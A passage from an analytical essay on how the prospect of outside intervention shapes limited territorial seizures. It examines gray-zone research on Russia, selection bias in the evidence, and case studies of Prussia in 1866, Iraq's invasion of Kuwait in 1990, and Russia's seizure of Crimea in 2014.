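The best quantitative evidence on outsiders comes from research on the gray zone, where the outsider's commitment varies from one target to the next. *Competing in the Gray Zone* (Pettyjohn and Wasser 2020) defines gray-zone tactics as ambiguous political, economic, informational or military actions, aimed mainly at public opinion, that advance a state's interests while avoiding retaliation, escalation or third-party intervention. It treats the gray zone as a set of tactics rather than a phase between peace and war, because Russia uses such actions across the whole range of conflict. Since the definition includes avoiding intervention, classifying an attack as gray-zone cannot show whether the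 fear of intervention limits what challengers do. Testing that requires comparing attacks with each other.

*The Shadow of Deterrence* (Gannon, Gartzke and colleagues, 2024) makes such a comparison, starting with two ways to interpret a limited attack. One is that deterrence failed. New tools such as cyber operations and soldiers without insignia have made low-level aggression so effective that the challenger can easily get what it wants without a larger attack. The other is that deterrence worked, at least in part. The challenger would have preferred a larger attack but settled for a weaker one because it believed the defender might escalate.

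A single limited attack doesn't show whether the challenger wanted to go no further or held back for fear of a wider war. Suppose, with invented numbers, that attacks range in intensity from 0 to 10 and that a challenger would choose 6 if there were no danger of a wider war. If the defender would go to war over anything above 8, or above 7, the challenger still chooses 6. If the defender's limit is 4, the challenger has to choose 4. An observer who sees only that attack can't tell this challenger from one that wanted 4 all along.

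*Rethinking Deterrence in Gray Zone Conflict* (Delafield, Fishbein and colleagues, 2022) tests whether the attack changes when the limit does by comparing three of Russia's neighbors with different ties to NATO. The essay's seven authors include all four who wrote *The Shadow of Deterrence*.

Estonia joined NATO in 2004. Three years later, after the removal of a Soviet-era statue, Russia launched a wave of cyberattacks that overloaded Estonia's computer networks. Estonian law enforcement dealt with them, and the essay places them at the low end of Russian aggression. Georgia had only a loose promise of eventual membership when Russia intervened in its breakaway regions of South Ossetia and Abkhazia in 2008. Russia openly used massed conventional forces there. Ukraine falls between the two. It had no commitment from NATO either, but it borders NATO members such as Poland and Hungary, so the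 alliance had more reason to care about it. Russia seized Crimea in 2014, then supported separatists and mounted cyber campaigns, but it avoided an open invasion like the one in Georgia until 2022.

Russia used more force in Georgia, where it had less reason to fear NATO, than in Ukraine, where it arguably had more at stake, above all the naval port of Sevastopol. If Russia's own interest had set the level of force, one would expect it to have attacked Ukraine more harshly.

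Gannon and colleagues also analyzed 82 Russian interventions between 1994 and 2018. According to the essay in E-International Relations, these were less intense against NATO members. Russia might use special forces against states with little deterrent protection, but it shifted to cyberattacks and attempts at election interference against better protected ones. The team concludes that NATO's deterrent threat appears to partly restrain Russian activity.

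This supports the idea behind the intervention threshold, that a challenger adjusts its attack to what an outsider will tolerate, but there are other possible explanations. Ukraine had about ten times Georgia's population and would have been much harder to invade, so Russia may have held back for that reason. A quarrel over a statue was also unlikely to start a ground war, whether or not Estonia was in NATO. Finally, NATO has been reluctant to admit states with unresolved territorial conflicts involving Russia, which are the states where Russian troops are most likely to fight. Some of the difference between members and non-members may therefore have existed before the members joined.

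In the model, improving the target's ability to resist limited attacks can bring more peace, but it can also push the challenger into open war, depending on how attractive war is to the challenger. Suppose that a gray-zone campaign is worth 10 to the challenger, that leaving the target alone is worth 0, and that better defenses turn the 10 into a loss of 1. A challenger that would lose 3 in an open war then gives up, while one that would gain 4 goes to war. Only the second had been using the gray zone as a substitute for a war it expected to win.

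On January 16, 2022, Gannon, Gartzke and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Why Did Russia Escalate Its Gray Zone Conflict in Ukraine?* that Russia was slowly losing its limited war in Ukraine. Ukrainian forces had improved, and the United States had committed $2.5 billion in aid since 2014. Russian cyberattacks had barely affected the fighting, and Ukraine was moving closer to the West. Russia could accept its loss of influence, continue a failing campaign, or invade openly. It invaded on February 24, after the Biden administration had signaled that an invasion would bring severe sanctions but no large deployment of American troops to Ukraine.

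The article did not predict the invasion, since it left open whether the troop movements were a bluff, but the sequence of events fits its model well. Outside help had made gray-zone attacks less rewarding for Russia without making a full invasion much more likely to bring NATO into the war. The article concludes that a government which cares most about avoiding war may sometimes do better to tolerate gray-zone attacks, while one that wants to deny the challenger any further gains should resist them and prepare for a conventional war at the same time.

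### The cases that never happened

All these counts share a selection problem. Challengers tend to avoid places where they expect an outsider to fight, so the counts leave out the seizures that were deterred by the prospect of outside intervention.

The effect can be large. Suppose that challengers want to take 100 places and that outsiders would fight for 40 of them. Challengers recognize 38 of the 40 and stay away, but they misjudge the other 2 and seize them, along with the 60 places that outsiders would not defend. The list then contains 62 seizures, and outsiders fought over 2 of them, or about 3 percent. A reader might conclude that outsiders hardly matter, even though they had kept 38 places safe. A challenger that took 3 percent as its own risk and moved against one of those 38 would end up in a fight with outsiders.

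No outsider fired a shot in the island cases. This may be because outsiders don't care about islands, or because challengers have successfully avoided the islands outsiders do care about. Only the first explanation would suggest that more islands could be seized without drawing outsiders in.

The Russian data are better in this respect because they include attacks of different intensity, which makes it possible to detect a challenger that lowered its aims without giving them up, like the attacker in Suzanne Werner's argument. But a list of interventions cannot show how many attacks NATO prevented altogether. If NATO prevented many, comparing only the attacks that took place may understate its influence.

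Selection can also make outsiders look more important than they are. Powerful states tend to form alliances with countries they care about, and these may be better armed or harder to reach. If challengers leave such countries alone, observers may credit the alliance when the country's own army or geography deterred the attack. A small seizure also doesn't prove that the challenger feared outside intervention, since the disputed area may have been small, or the officer in charge may have wanted no more territory.

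More cases of the same kind would not solve this. Cases in which an outsider's commitment changed for reasons unrelated to the dispute would help, because they would show how the challenger's aims changed in response. Failing that, letters, minutes and memoirs sometimes record what leaders wanted, which outsiders worried them, and what they decided to leave untouched as a result.

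## How much to take: Prussia in 1866 and Iraq in 1990

Prussia in 1866 and Iraq in 1990 each beat their target quickly. Prussia kept what it took, but a coalition led by the United States drove Iraq out of Kuwait within seven months. Records survive from both cases. Otto von Bismarck, Prussia's chief minister, described in his memoirs how he argued for stopping early, and American forces captured many of the Iraqi government's files and recordings in 2003.

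### Bismarck's quarrel with his king

Prussia and Austria went to war in June 1866 over which of them would lead the German states. On July 3 the Prussian army defeated Austria's main army at Königgrätz, in Bohemia, and could then advance on Vienna.

France was the outsider Prussia had most reason to fear. Austria had just offered its Italian province of Venetia to the French emperor, Napoleon III, who proposed an armistice and offered to mediate. His foreign minister wanted to back the mediation by sending troops to the Rhine, where Prussia had few. Napoleon agreed and then changed his mind. Much of his army was unready, and part of it was in Mexico.

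Prussia accepted French mediation, which let it ask what France would tolerate instead of guessing. But its army kept marching while its ambassador in Paris bargained over terms. By mid-July Napoleon had agreed that Austria should leave German affairs, that Prussia should lead a federation of the states north of the river Main, and that the states south of it should stay independent.

Bismarck still had to persuade his own side to stop. According to his *Memoirs* (1906), he was ill, so the king held a council of war in Bismarck's room on July 23. Only Bismarck wanted peace on the terms Austria had offered, and the king sided with the generals. Bismarck went into the next room and wept. He then wrote down his reasons and asked the king to relieve him of his office if the war went on. The next day, two colonels told him that cholera had left barely half of their troops fit for service. He expected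 the disease to get much worse if the army moved on into Hungary.

Bismarck's main political argument was that if Prussia injured Austria severely, Austria would side with France and every other opponent of Prussia in later wars. He also argued that pieces of Bohemia and Austrian Silesia would not make Prussia stronger, and he wanted to be able to renew the friendship with Austria later. The king did not dispute any of this, but he thought that Austria, as the chief culprit, ought to lose land. Bismarck answered that their task was to pursue a policy, not to sit in judgment. The king gave way after the crown prince took Bismarck's side.

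The German edition of the memoirs, *Gedanken und Erinnerungen* (1905), also covers the more immediate danger that Prussia would have to fight France as well as Austria. It discusses how Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, viewed such a war, and the risk that French and south German forces would combine. Bismarck therefore had reason to limit Prussia's aims, both to keep France out of this war and to keep Austria from joining France in the next one.

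Bismarck dictated the memoirs in the 1890s, after losing office, and historians have doubted that he was as isolated in 1866 as he remembered. Moltke, for one, seems to have been reluctant to risk the army's gains. Even in Bismarck's version, the king argues mostly about land, so the quarrel may have been more about how much to demand than about whether to march on. The cholera also gave Prussia a reason to stop, unrelated to France.

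### What Prussia took anyway

Prussia and Austria signed preliminary terms at Nikolsburg on July 26 and a final peace at Prague on August 23. Austria accepted the end of the German Confederation, the league it had led since 1815, and agreed to stay out of whatever replaced it. Austria also gave up its rights in Schleswig and Holstein, two duchies that it and Prussia had taken from Denmark in 1864, and paid an indemnity. Venetia went to Italy, which had fought on Prussia's side, but Prussia took no Austrian land.

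Prussia was much less restrained in north Germany. It deposed the ruling families of Hanover, Hesse-Kassel and Nassau and annexed their states, along with Schleswig, Holstein and the free city of Frankfurt. The annexations added more than four million people to a state of about nineteen million and connected Prussia's eastern provinces with its western ones.

Prussia limited its aims only where the powers that could still hurt it cared most. Austria cared about its own land and about Saxony, which had fought beside it, and Prussia left Saxony intact as a member of the new northern federation. France wanted to keep Prussia out of the south. Neither would fight for Hanover, and Napoleon had accepted large annexations in the north before Prussia and Austria signed at Nikolsburg. The worked model gave the outsider a single value for the whole territory, but France valued some parts of Germany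 more than others, and Prussia could take a great deal because it chose the parts France valued least.

Bismarck also preferred taking whole states to taking slices of them. The Prussian king wanted to take some land from every German state that had fought Prussia. Bismarck objected that rulers who kept part of their territory would want the rest back and might look for foreign help to get it. Removing a ruler did not entirely remove this risk. The king of Hanover went into exile in Austria and kept up his claim, but no great power was willing to fight for him.

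The settlement did not satisfy France for long. In August Napoleon asked for land on the left bank of the Rhine as compensation. Bismarck refused and used the request to alarm the southern states, which signed secret military alliances with Prussia. These alliances greatly reduced the value of the southern states' independence, which was the main thing France had won for itself at Nikolsburg.

Prussia and France went to war four years later. Bismarck recalls shortening a telegram from the king so that it would provoke the French, and telling two generals that "it is important that we should be the ones attacked". Austria stayed neutral. The lenient peace of 1866 may have helped keep it out, but so did pressure from Russia and early Prussian victories. Restraint toward Austria had kept France out of the war of 1866, but it had not settled the conflict between France and Prussia.

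### The smaller options in Kuwait

Iraq came out of its war with Iran in 1988 heavily in debt. According to ADST (2016), an American association that collects diplomats' recollections, Iraq owed about $37 billion to Gulf creditors and wanted Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates to treat the loans as payment for protecting them from Iran. It also accused Kuwait of pumping so much oil that the price fell, and of drilling at an angle into the Rumaila oil field on the border.

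Even at the last talks, on July 31, 1990, Iraq asked for much less than it took two days later. According to a chronology in GulfLINK (1996), a US Defense Department archive, Iraq demanded that Kuwait pay for oil from Rumaila, forgive the war loans, and lease or cede the island of Bubiyan.

The land in dispute was a small part of Kuwait. The Rumaila oil field is about 50 miles long, and only the southernmost two miles lie inside Kuwait, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Oil Field, 2 Isles May Be Iraq's Real Goal* (1990). Bubiyan and the smaller island of Warbah are barren mud flats, but ships bound for Iraq's main ports have to sail around them. Together the islands make up about 5 percent of Kuwait's area.

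The Iraqi leadership considered stopping there, or not far beyond. Chardell (2023), in *The Origins of the Iraqi Invasion of Kuwait Reconsidered*, describes a Plan A to seize both islands and push no more than 30 to 50 kilometers into Kuwait, and a Plan B to take the whole country. Plan A was the more likely choice until late July, when Saddam concluded that holding all of Kuwait would give him more leverage to deter the United States and Israel.

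That account rests on books by the Egyptian journalist Mohamed Heikal and by Saad al-Bazzaz, a former head of the Iraqi News Agency, and other evidence makes the timing less certain. *Iraqi Perspectives Project Phase II Um Al-Ma'arik (The Mother of All Battles)* (Woods 2008), the main study of the captured records, shows that Iraqi aircraft had photographed targets in Kuwait City by July 11. Ra'ad Hamdani, who commanded an armored brigade, learned on July 20 that his troops would help to occupy the country. This astonished him because he had expected at most to retake an oil-bearing strip along the border. Iraq was therefore preparing the larger invasion at least ten days before its last talks with Kuwait. Saddam may have kept both plans open and chosen between them late. Woods found no record of the decision, because Saddam made his most important choices in small, closed groups.

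Even Plan A was a large seizure. Kuwait is only about 200 kilometers from north to south, and an Iraqi force 50 kilometers inside it would have threatened the capital. The plan would also have left the ruling family in power and free to invite American troops. This mattered because, in Chardell's account, Saddam believed that Kuwait was overproducing oil as part of an American and Israeli plot to weaken Iraq before an Israeli air strike. He and his advisers decided that removing the family was their only way out. Bismarck had reasoned similarly when he objected to leaving resentful princes with half their land.

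### What Saddam Hussein expected of the United States

On July 25 the American ambassador, April Glaspie, told Saddam that her government took no position on his dispute with Kuwait. Chardell shows that this was routine language, which American officials had used with Iraqi diplomats several times in the previous week, so Saddam learned little new from it. This weakens the common explanation that he invaded because he thought the United States had given him permission.

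Other signals conflicted. On July 24 a State Department spokeswoman told reporters that the United States had no defense treaty with Kuwait. The next day, Iraq's military intelligence directorate sent the commander of the invasion force an assessment of possible foreign intervention. According to a later Iraqi summary that Woods cites, the directorate noted that the United States had declared it would intervene to help Kuwait. Senior Iraqi officers therefore had this warning a week before the invasion, but the summary does not show how seriously Saddam took it.

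Chardell goes further and argues that Saddam did not count on American inaction. In February 1990 Saddam said publicly that the decline of the Soviet Union had left the United States dominant, and that Japan and a united Europe would restore a balance within five years. A challenger that expects the main outsider to weaken would normally wait. According to Chardell, Saddam did not because he believed that the United States and Israel were already acting against him and that waiting was too dangerous. Shortly before the coalition attacked, Saddam told the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat that "this is not our timing".

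Statements made after the invasion are weak evidence for this, because they also served as excuses. The Wilson Center's *A New Release from the Saddam Files*, for example, quotes Saddam telling officials that America had decided to attack Iraq before August 2. Chardell's case is stronger because he finds the same fears in Iraqi statements and intelligence reports from months before the invasion, and because American, British and Israeli officials privately judged the fears genuine.

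Saddam could have expected a hostile response and still thought he would survive it. In February 1990 he said that the United States had left Lebanon as soon as some Marines were killed there. Woods sees such remarks as signs of a growing belief that America was unwilling to use force decisively. In captured transcripts from the war, Saddam predicted that the United States would falter even if it lost only one soldier for every four Iraqis, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser (2011).

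This suggests Saddam was less wrong about whether the United States would act than about the losses it would accept. If he expected it to respond to any seizure but avoid a long ground war, taking all of Kuwait made some sense. He would face sanctions and perhaps air strikes either way, and holding the whole country would give him more to bargain with. But he made many of his boasts to an audience, including subordinates who were eager to agree, so they may overstate his confidence.

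### Annexation and the coalition

The invasion went much as the Iraqi planners had hoped. They had made speed the priority, and one commander recalled advancing at 40 kilometers an hour, twice the rate he had planned. Special forces had orders to seize the ruling family, but the emir escaped to Saudi Arabia. Like the king of Hanover, he went into exile, but in his case outsiders were willing to fight.

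Iraq first set up a puppet government and then, on August 8, announced that Kuwait had merged with Iraq. Saddam had put the merger to his ministers a few days after the invasion. In the recording Woods describes, he tells them that the leadership has already decided on it and asks what they think, and they praise it. Later in August Iraq made Kuwait its nineteenth province, but attached the northern border area and the islands to the existing province of Basra.

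That division encouraged speculation that Saddam might give up most of Kuwait and keep the north. By October, the Los Angeles Times reported, American officials worried that he would do this and present the return of land he had never really wanted as a concession. The United States insisted on a complete withdrawal, arguing that any land Kuwait gave up while Iraqi troops were on its soil would reward the invasion.

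Saddam was unwilling to retreat anyway, and told a Soviet delegation on October 6 that any withdrawal would be a crushing defeat for Iraq and the Arabs. Bismarck had found it hard to persuade his king to give up land that Prussia did not yet hold. Saddam had publicly annexed Kuwait, so even a withdrawal that left Iraq with the islands and Rumaila would have looked like a loss.

On the day Iraq invaded Kuwait, the United Nations Security Council demanded that it withdraw, and four days later the Council imposed sanctions. The United States began sending troops to Saudi Arabia within a week. In November it roughly doubled its planned force, and the Security Council authorized states to use force if Iraq had not left Kuwait by January 15, 1991. Iraqi leaders thought that delay would help them. Taha Ramadan, one of Saddam's senior deputies, predicted in early November that the coalition would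 weaken and the sanctions would start to break down. The coalition began its air campaign on January 17 and its ground offensive on February 24, and had driven Iraq out of Kuwait by February 28.

### Would a smaller seizure have gone unanswered?

Some evidence suggests that Iraq could have kept a smaller gain. The United States was neutral on who owned the disputed land. American officials had believed that Saddam wanted only the islands and the tip of the oil field, but had not put troops in Kuwait. Glaspie later said that nobody had thought the Iraqis would take all of Kuwait. If officials expected a small seizure and did little to prevent it, they probably did not regard it as worth a war.

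Iraq had already tried a small seizure in 1973, when its troops took a Kuwaiti border post at Samita. Saudi Arabia sent soldiers to support Kuwait, other Arab states pressed Iraq to leave, and it did. The United States did not fight. A small seizure in 1990 might have ended the same way, with Iraq under pressure from its neighbors but in no danger of a large war. Iraq's withdrawal in 1973 also shows that a challenger may be unable to keep a gain even if it is too small for a great power to fight over.

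The American refusal to let Iraq keep any of its gains after the invasion is evidence on the other side, but it is weaker than it looks. By October, Iraq had abolished a member state of the United Nations, and a partial withdrawal would have let it profit from that. Seizing two islands in August would have presented the United States with a different choice, and one on which its Arab partners might have disagreed. I don't think the evidence shows that Plan A was as safe as seizing the islands, though, because troops 50 kilometers inside Kuwait would have looked like the first stage of a larger invasion.

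Oil explains part of the response, and the amount Iraq gained depended on how much of Kuwait it took. Iraq and Kuwait together held about a fifth of the world's known oil reserves. Most of Kuwait's oil lies in the south, near the Saudi border, so Iraq would have gained little of it by stopping at Rumaila and the islands. But oil cannot be the whole explanation, because no outsider fought to reverse Iraq's 1980 invasion of Iran, another major producer. One difference is that Iran's government, unlike Kuwait's, was hostile to the United States.

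The threat to Saudi Arabia probably mattered more in the first weeks. Taking all of Kuwait brought Iraqi divisions close to the main Saudi oil fields, and Saudi Arabia held about another quarter of the world's reserves. Woods found no sign in the Iraqi documents of a serious plan to invade Saudi Arabia as part of the initial attack. Outsiders could not know that in August 1990, and they had just watched Iraq take far more than they expected. By November, Izzat al-Duri, another of Saddam's deputies, was warning that the United States would fight a full-scale war if it had concluded that Iraq would go on from Kuwait to Saudi Arabia. Under Plan A, most of Kuwait would still have separated Iraqi forces from Saudi Arabia.

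However, the United States could have defended Saudi Arabia without freeing Kuwait, and the end of the Cold War made freeing Kuwait much easier. The Soviet Union, long Iraq's main arms supplier, voted for the resolution authorizing force, which it could have vetoed. The United States could also move an army corps from Germany to the Gulf because it no longer feared a Soviet attack in Europe. Ten years earlier, it might well have defended Saudi Arabia but left Iraq in control of Kuwait, under sanctions.

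These differences limit what the comparison with Prussia can show about the size of gains. Prussia abolished four states and gained more than twice as many people as lived in Kuwait, so it did not succeed by taking less than Iraq. It faced a France that was unready to fight, at a time when victors routinely annexed land. Iraq faced a much stronger outsider with troops available, and by then international law prohibited conquest. Prussia also learned from Napoleon what he would accept before it annexed anything, whereas Iraq acted first and left the United States to work out where it would stop.

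## Crimea, 2014

Russia, like Iraq in 1990, seized territory without first finding out what outsiders would accept. It took only about 4.5 percent of Ukraine's land, but Crimea was still a large gain. The peninsula covers about 27,000 square kilometers, about one and a half times the area of Kuwait, and about 2 million people lived there, roughly as many as in Kuwait in 1990. According to Brookings' *Crimea* (2016), the seizure surprised almost everyone outside the Kremlin. Russia completed it in about a month, and no outsider used force to reverse it.

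### From Yanukovych's fall to annexation

In November 2013 Ukraine's president, Viktor Yanukovych, refused to sign an association agreement with the European Union, and protesters filled the Maidan, Kyiv's central square. The confrontation turned violent and Yanukovych fled. Parliament removed him on February 22, 2014, and a pro-Western interim government took over. *Lessons from Russia's Operations in Crimea and Eastern Ukraine* (Kofman, Migacheva and colleagues, 2017), a study for the American research organization RAND, dates the start of the Russian operation to February 22 and 23, when elite infantry and airborne battalions left their bases. Aircraft carried some of them close to the strait that separates Russia from Crimea.

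Russia already had about 12,000 military personnel on the peninsula, because its Black Sea Fleet leased a base at Sevastopol. The only infantry among them was one naval brigade. On February 24 the Sevastopol city council installed a Russian citizen as mayor, and naval infantry drove armored vehicles into the city square, which violated the lease. A landing ship brought 200 special forces soldiers the next day. On February 26 President Vladimir Putin ordered a snap exercise involving 150,000 troops in western and central Russia. The exercise drew attention away from Crimea and helped hide the flights moving more troops toward it.

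On February 27, fifty special forces soldiers posing as a local militia seized the Crimean parliament and raised a Russian flag over it. That night, soldiers without insignia surrounded Belbek air base. On February 28, Russian troops took Simferopol airport, canceled all flights and began bringing in paratroopers. On March 1, the upper house of Russia's parliament authorized Putin to use force anywhere in Ukraine. That weekend, reinforcements arrived by sea and spread out to encircle Ukrainian bases. Russian ships blockaded the Ukrainian fleet, and its commander defected to Russia.

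Most of the bases held out under siege for more than two weeks. Russian officers made informal arrangements with the trapped garrisons to avoid violence, but they also cut off electricity to some bases and pressed the soldiers to defect. Few defected before the annexation. On March 4 about 300 unarmed Ukrainian soldiers marched from Belbek to a Russian checkpoint with Western journalists beside them. The Russians fired into the air and called their superiors for orders.

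Regular army units with artillery, air defenses and anti-ship missiles began crossing the strait on March 6. On the same day the Crimean parliament voted to join Russia and set a referendum for March 16, having first chosen May 25 and then March 30. Officially, 97 percent voted to join Russia on a turnout of 83 percent, which would be about four-fifths of all eligible voters. *Salami Tactics* cites much lower but inconclusive estimates from Putin's own Human Rights Council of 50 to 60 percent in favor on a turnout of 30 percent, or less than a fifth of eligible voters. The ballot offered no option to keep things as they were, and foreign troops controlled the streets.

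Putin signed the annexation treaty on March 18, and Russian forces seized the remaining bases over the following week. Kofman and colleagues count perhaps six deaths connected with the operation. A vigilante shot two of them, a Ukrainian warrant officer and a Russian Cossack, during negotiations outside a base.

Putin told reporters on March 4 that there were no Russian soldiers on Crimean soil and that he had no plans to annex the peninsula. He said the armed men were local self-defense groups who might have bought their uniforms in shops. In April, a month after the annexation, he acknowledged that Russian servicemen had "of course" backed those groups.

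### What outsiders did meanwhile

No outsider had a treaty duty to defend Ukraine. NATO's promise of mutual defense covers only its members. Ukraine had assurances from the United States, Britain and Russia in the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, which accompanied its decision to give up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its soil. The three governments promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it, but none promised to fight for it. They also promised to consult one another if questions arose about these commitments, and to seek action by the UN Security Council if Ukraine faced aggression involving nuclear weapons. When Ukraine called for consultations in March, the American and British foreign ministers met their Ukrainian counterpart in Paris, but Russia's foreign minister did not attend.

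| Date | Outside response | Situation in Crimea |
|---|---|---|
| Feb. 28 | The Security Council meets in private; President Barack Obama warns of "costs" | Russian troops hold the parliament and Simferopol airport |
| March 2 | NATO condemns the escalation; the other G8 countries stop preparing for a summit in Russia | Russian troops are encircling Ukrainian bases |
| March 6 | The United States authorizes sanctions but names no Russian official; the EU suspends visa talks | Regular army units start to arrive |
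| March 15 | Russia vetoes a Security Council resolution rejecting the referendum | Kyiv no longer has effective command of its units |
| March 17 | The United States and the EU freeze the assets of Russian officials | The Crimean parliament declares independence |
| March 24 | The other G8 countries suspend Russia | Russia has annexed Crimea and is taking the last bases |

The Security Council acted quickly by its own standards. According to Security Council Report's *Private Meeting and Consultations on Ukraine* (2014), Ukraine's request for an urgent meeting arrived on the morning of February 28, and the private session was due to start at three that afternoon. But Russia could veto any resolution. NATO took three days from the seizure of the parliament to issue a joint condemnation. The first penalties on Russian officials came 18 days after the seizure, one day before the annexation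 treaty.

The United States and the 28 EU members needed those 18 days to agree on sanctions. American leaders ruled out force early. "We don't need a war," Obama said. The 18 days therefore don't show that Russia acted before the United States could decide whether to intervene. The military result would have been the same if the United States had taken an hour or a month to rule out force.

By the end of 2015 Russia's prime minister, Dmitry Medvedev, put the cost of the sanctions at more than $100 billion. Maass suspects that Putin had expected less damage, because oil sold for about $100 a barrel when he took Crimea and the later fall in its price made the sanctions hurt more. At home, Putin's approval rating rose by about 20 points, to more than 80 percent.

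### Why Ukraine did not fight

Ukraine's National Security and Defense Council met on February 28, the day after the parliament was seized. Ukraine published the transcript two years later. RFE/RL's *Behind Closed Doors* describes a 37-page record of near panic among officials who had been in power for less than a week. An abridged English translation appears in Euromaidan Press's *Could Ukraine have fought off Crimean occupation?* (2019).

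Ihor Teniukh, the acting defense minister, told the council that he had 15,000 troops in Crimea but that at most 2,000 would obey an order to use their weapons. He said he could gather another 5,000 combat-ready soldiers from the whole country, but if he sent them to the peninsula, the Russians would destroy them and nobody would be left to defend Kyiv. He reported 38,000 Russian troops along the border and warned that an invasion from the north could reach the capital in a day. The head of the security service, Valentyn Nalyvaichenko, said that the armed forces were demoralized and that many of their members did not accept the new government.

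Oleksandr Turchynov, the acting president, wanted to impose martial law. During the meeting he took a call from Sergei Naryshkin, the speaker of the lower house of Russia's parliament, who passed on a threat from Putin that Moscow would treat Ukraine's leaders as war criminals if even one Russian died. Turchynov put martial law to a vote and was the only one in favor. He then ordered mobilization and allowed troops to use their weapons if the Russians stormed their bases.

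Outsiders had also advised Ukraine not to fight. Nalyvaichenko reported that "both Americans and Germans in one voice" were asking Ukraine not to start active operations, because their intelligence suggested that Putin would use such operations as an excuse for a large invasion. He added that Western partners needed time to make decisions. Yulia Tymoshenko, who led the largest party in the governing coalition, had heard the same from foreign contacts. She argued that Ukraine had to listen to its partners because it was powerless without them.

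Outsiders were therefore urging Ukraine not to resist a seizure that they condemned. For the Western governments, the worst outcome was a Russian march on Kyiv, which a Ukrainian counterattack seemed likely to provoke. Russia gained from having a larger invasion in reserve, because its troops on the border made the loss of Crimea look like the lesser evil to both Ukraine and the countries advising it.

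The advice was probably not decisive. Arseniy Yatseniuk, the prime minister, was cautious for his own reasons. He reminded the council that Russia had used fighting in Georgia in 2008 as grounds for an open invasion, and said that the treasury was empty. According to EUobserver (2016), ministers also warned Turchynov that the West would not help. The transcript has to be read with some care, because Turchynov headed the council when it released the document and he comes across as the one person willing to act.

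The council also seems to have overestimated the force it faced. Teniukh put Russian combat forces in Crimea at more than 20,000. Tymoshenko said they outnumbered the Ukrainians ten to one, which is true only if one counts just the 2,000 or so Ukrainians expected to obey orders. According to Kofman and colleagues, Russia then had an incomplete naval brigade and several hundred special forces soldiers available for the takeover, and it was still outnumbered on March 1. Ukraine's one attempt at resistance in the air, when it scrambled fighters on February 28, led Russia to stop sending more helicopters. But Kofman and colleagues doubt that anyone can say whether a larger effort would have succeeded.

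### The missing insignia

The missing insignia did not hide the soldiers' identity for long. On the morning of February 28, less than two days after the seizure of the Crimean parliament, Turchynov told Ukraine's legislature that members of the Russian armed forces were moving around Crimea without permission, according to the Verkhovna Rada press service notice *Oleksandr Turchynov* (2014). Obama spoke publicly of Russian military movements inside Ukraine the same day. At the council meeting, Nalyvaichenko described the men at the airports as Russian servicemen, some of whom had already taken off their masks.

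Some people in Crimea were probably deceived for longer. Russian soldiers passed themselves off as local police or self-defense units, and paratroopers put on police uniforms to control crowds. Real local volunteers and former riot police worked beside them, which made the pretense easier to believe. Kofman and colleagues think the most important effect was persuading residents that the newcomers were not hostile.

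Foreign governments were much less certain about what Russia intended to do than about who the soldiers were, and their uncertainty about its intentions lasted far longer, until the annexation. Kofman and colleagues argue that Western officials took Moscow's denials as a sign that it wanted to negotiate and then back down. The officials urged caution and looked for a compromise that Putin could accept without embarrassment. On March 13, two weeks after the troops appeared, the American press was still writing about such an offer.

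Unlike the outsider in the worked model, these governments knew they were seeing an attack, but they could not tell whether Russia wanted a bargaining chip, a small client state or a new province. That kind of doubt also favors restraint, because a forceful response might destroy the chance of a settlement. Russia may not have decided, in which case better intelligence would not have helped much.

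The denials also meant that, until the treaty, Putin could have withdrawn the troops without admitting that he had sent them. Saddam Hussein could not have done the same in Kuwait because he had invaded openly.

### What speed and size contributed

Speed worked mainly against Ukraine. Within about a week of the operation's start, Kyiv had lost effective control of its units in Crimea. The Russians brought light vehicles and good radios instead of tanks, giving up firepower to reach the bases, airports and road crossings first. They risked being shot at by a better-armed garrison, but it did not fire. Heavy equipment followed in the second week, when a counterattack was unlikely.

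Speed would also have mattered against an outsider willing to fight. The anti-ship missiles and air defenses that began arriving on March 6 would have made it much more dangerous to come to Ukraine's aid by sea or air. No outsider tested these defenses, or Putin's later claim that he had been ready to put nuclear forces on alert.

It is harder to say how much the size of the gain mattered. The United States had few direct interests in Crimea, and Russia left Kyiv and the rest of the country alone at first. But Norberg (2014), in *The Use of Russia's Military in the Crimean Crisis*, pointed out that an unsolved dispute over the peninsula would make it virtually impossible for Ukraine to join NATO or the EU. If preventing this was Russia's main aim, it did not need to take more land.

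Stopping at Crimea also left a practical weakness, because the peninsula depended on the rest of Ukraine for water, gas and electricity. Norberg thought Ukraine might cut these off to pressure the Russian troops. A challenger that limits its aims to keep outsiders away may make gains that are awkward to hold.

### Explanations of what Russia was doing

Norberg, a Swedish defense analyst, argued on March 13, 2014, that Russia had planned the operation well in advance. He thought the large military exercise was partly a message to other countries to stay out. It stretched from the Kola Peninsula, near Norway, to the Ukrainian border, and Russian officials advertised its size without saying how many of the 150,000 troops went into the field. Maass also thinks Russia designed the operation to keep the United States out. In his account, Russia chose a place of secondary importance to Washington,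 took it quickly enough that only a war could reverse the result, and blamed local people for the takeover. Both infer the purpose from the effects, since neither had access to Russian deliberations.

Kofman and colleagues put more weight on surprising the Ukrainians. They regard the operation as a fairly traditional covert action that prepared the way for a conventional invasion. In their account, the exercise mainly disguised the movement of troops into Crimea, and the later buildup on the border was meant to intimidate Kyiv. Snap exercises of this size had been common since 2013, so this one is less likely to have been a special signal to NATO. Still, a large exercise could frighten both Kyiv and Washington.

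Others think Russia improvised the seizure. A 2015 Carnegie Endowment commentary argues that the collapse of Yanukovych's government took Putin by surprise and that his decisions from then on were mostly tactical and often contradictory. The political scientist Daniel Treisman, in *Why Putin took Crimea*, calls the seizure an improvised gambit that Putin developed under pressure. The political side of the operation supports this view. The Crimean parliament changed the date of the referendum twice, and Igor Girkin, a Russian paramilitary commander who took part, later said that armed men had to round up deputies for the vote.

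While the seizure was still going on, Yatseniuk told the council that no country was ready to help Ukraine, including the signatories of the Budapest Memorandum. This is the simplest explanation for why no outsider intervened. If he was right, the masks and the exercise did little to keep outsiders from fighting, because they would not have fought anyway. Two other cases support him: Russia openly invaded Georgia in 2008 and Ukraine in 2022, on a much larger scale, and no outsider sent troops into battle either time. Later nuclear threats complicate the comparison with 2022, but the 2008 case is fairly close.

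This last explanation concerns what outsiders would have done, while the other three concern Russia's aims. Putin could have planned carefully to avoid a Western intervention even if one was never likely. He could not have been certain of American restraint in February 2014, and precautions such as leaving off insignia were easy to take. The masks may also have delayed or softened sanctions, even if they had no effect on the chance of war.

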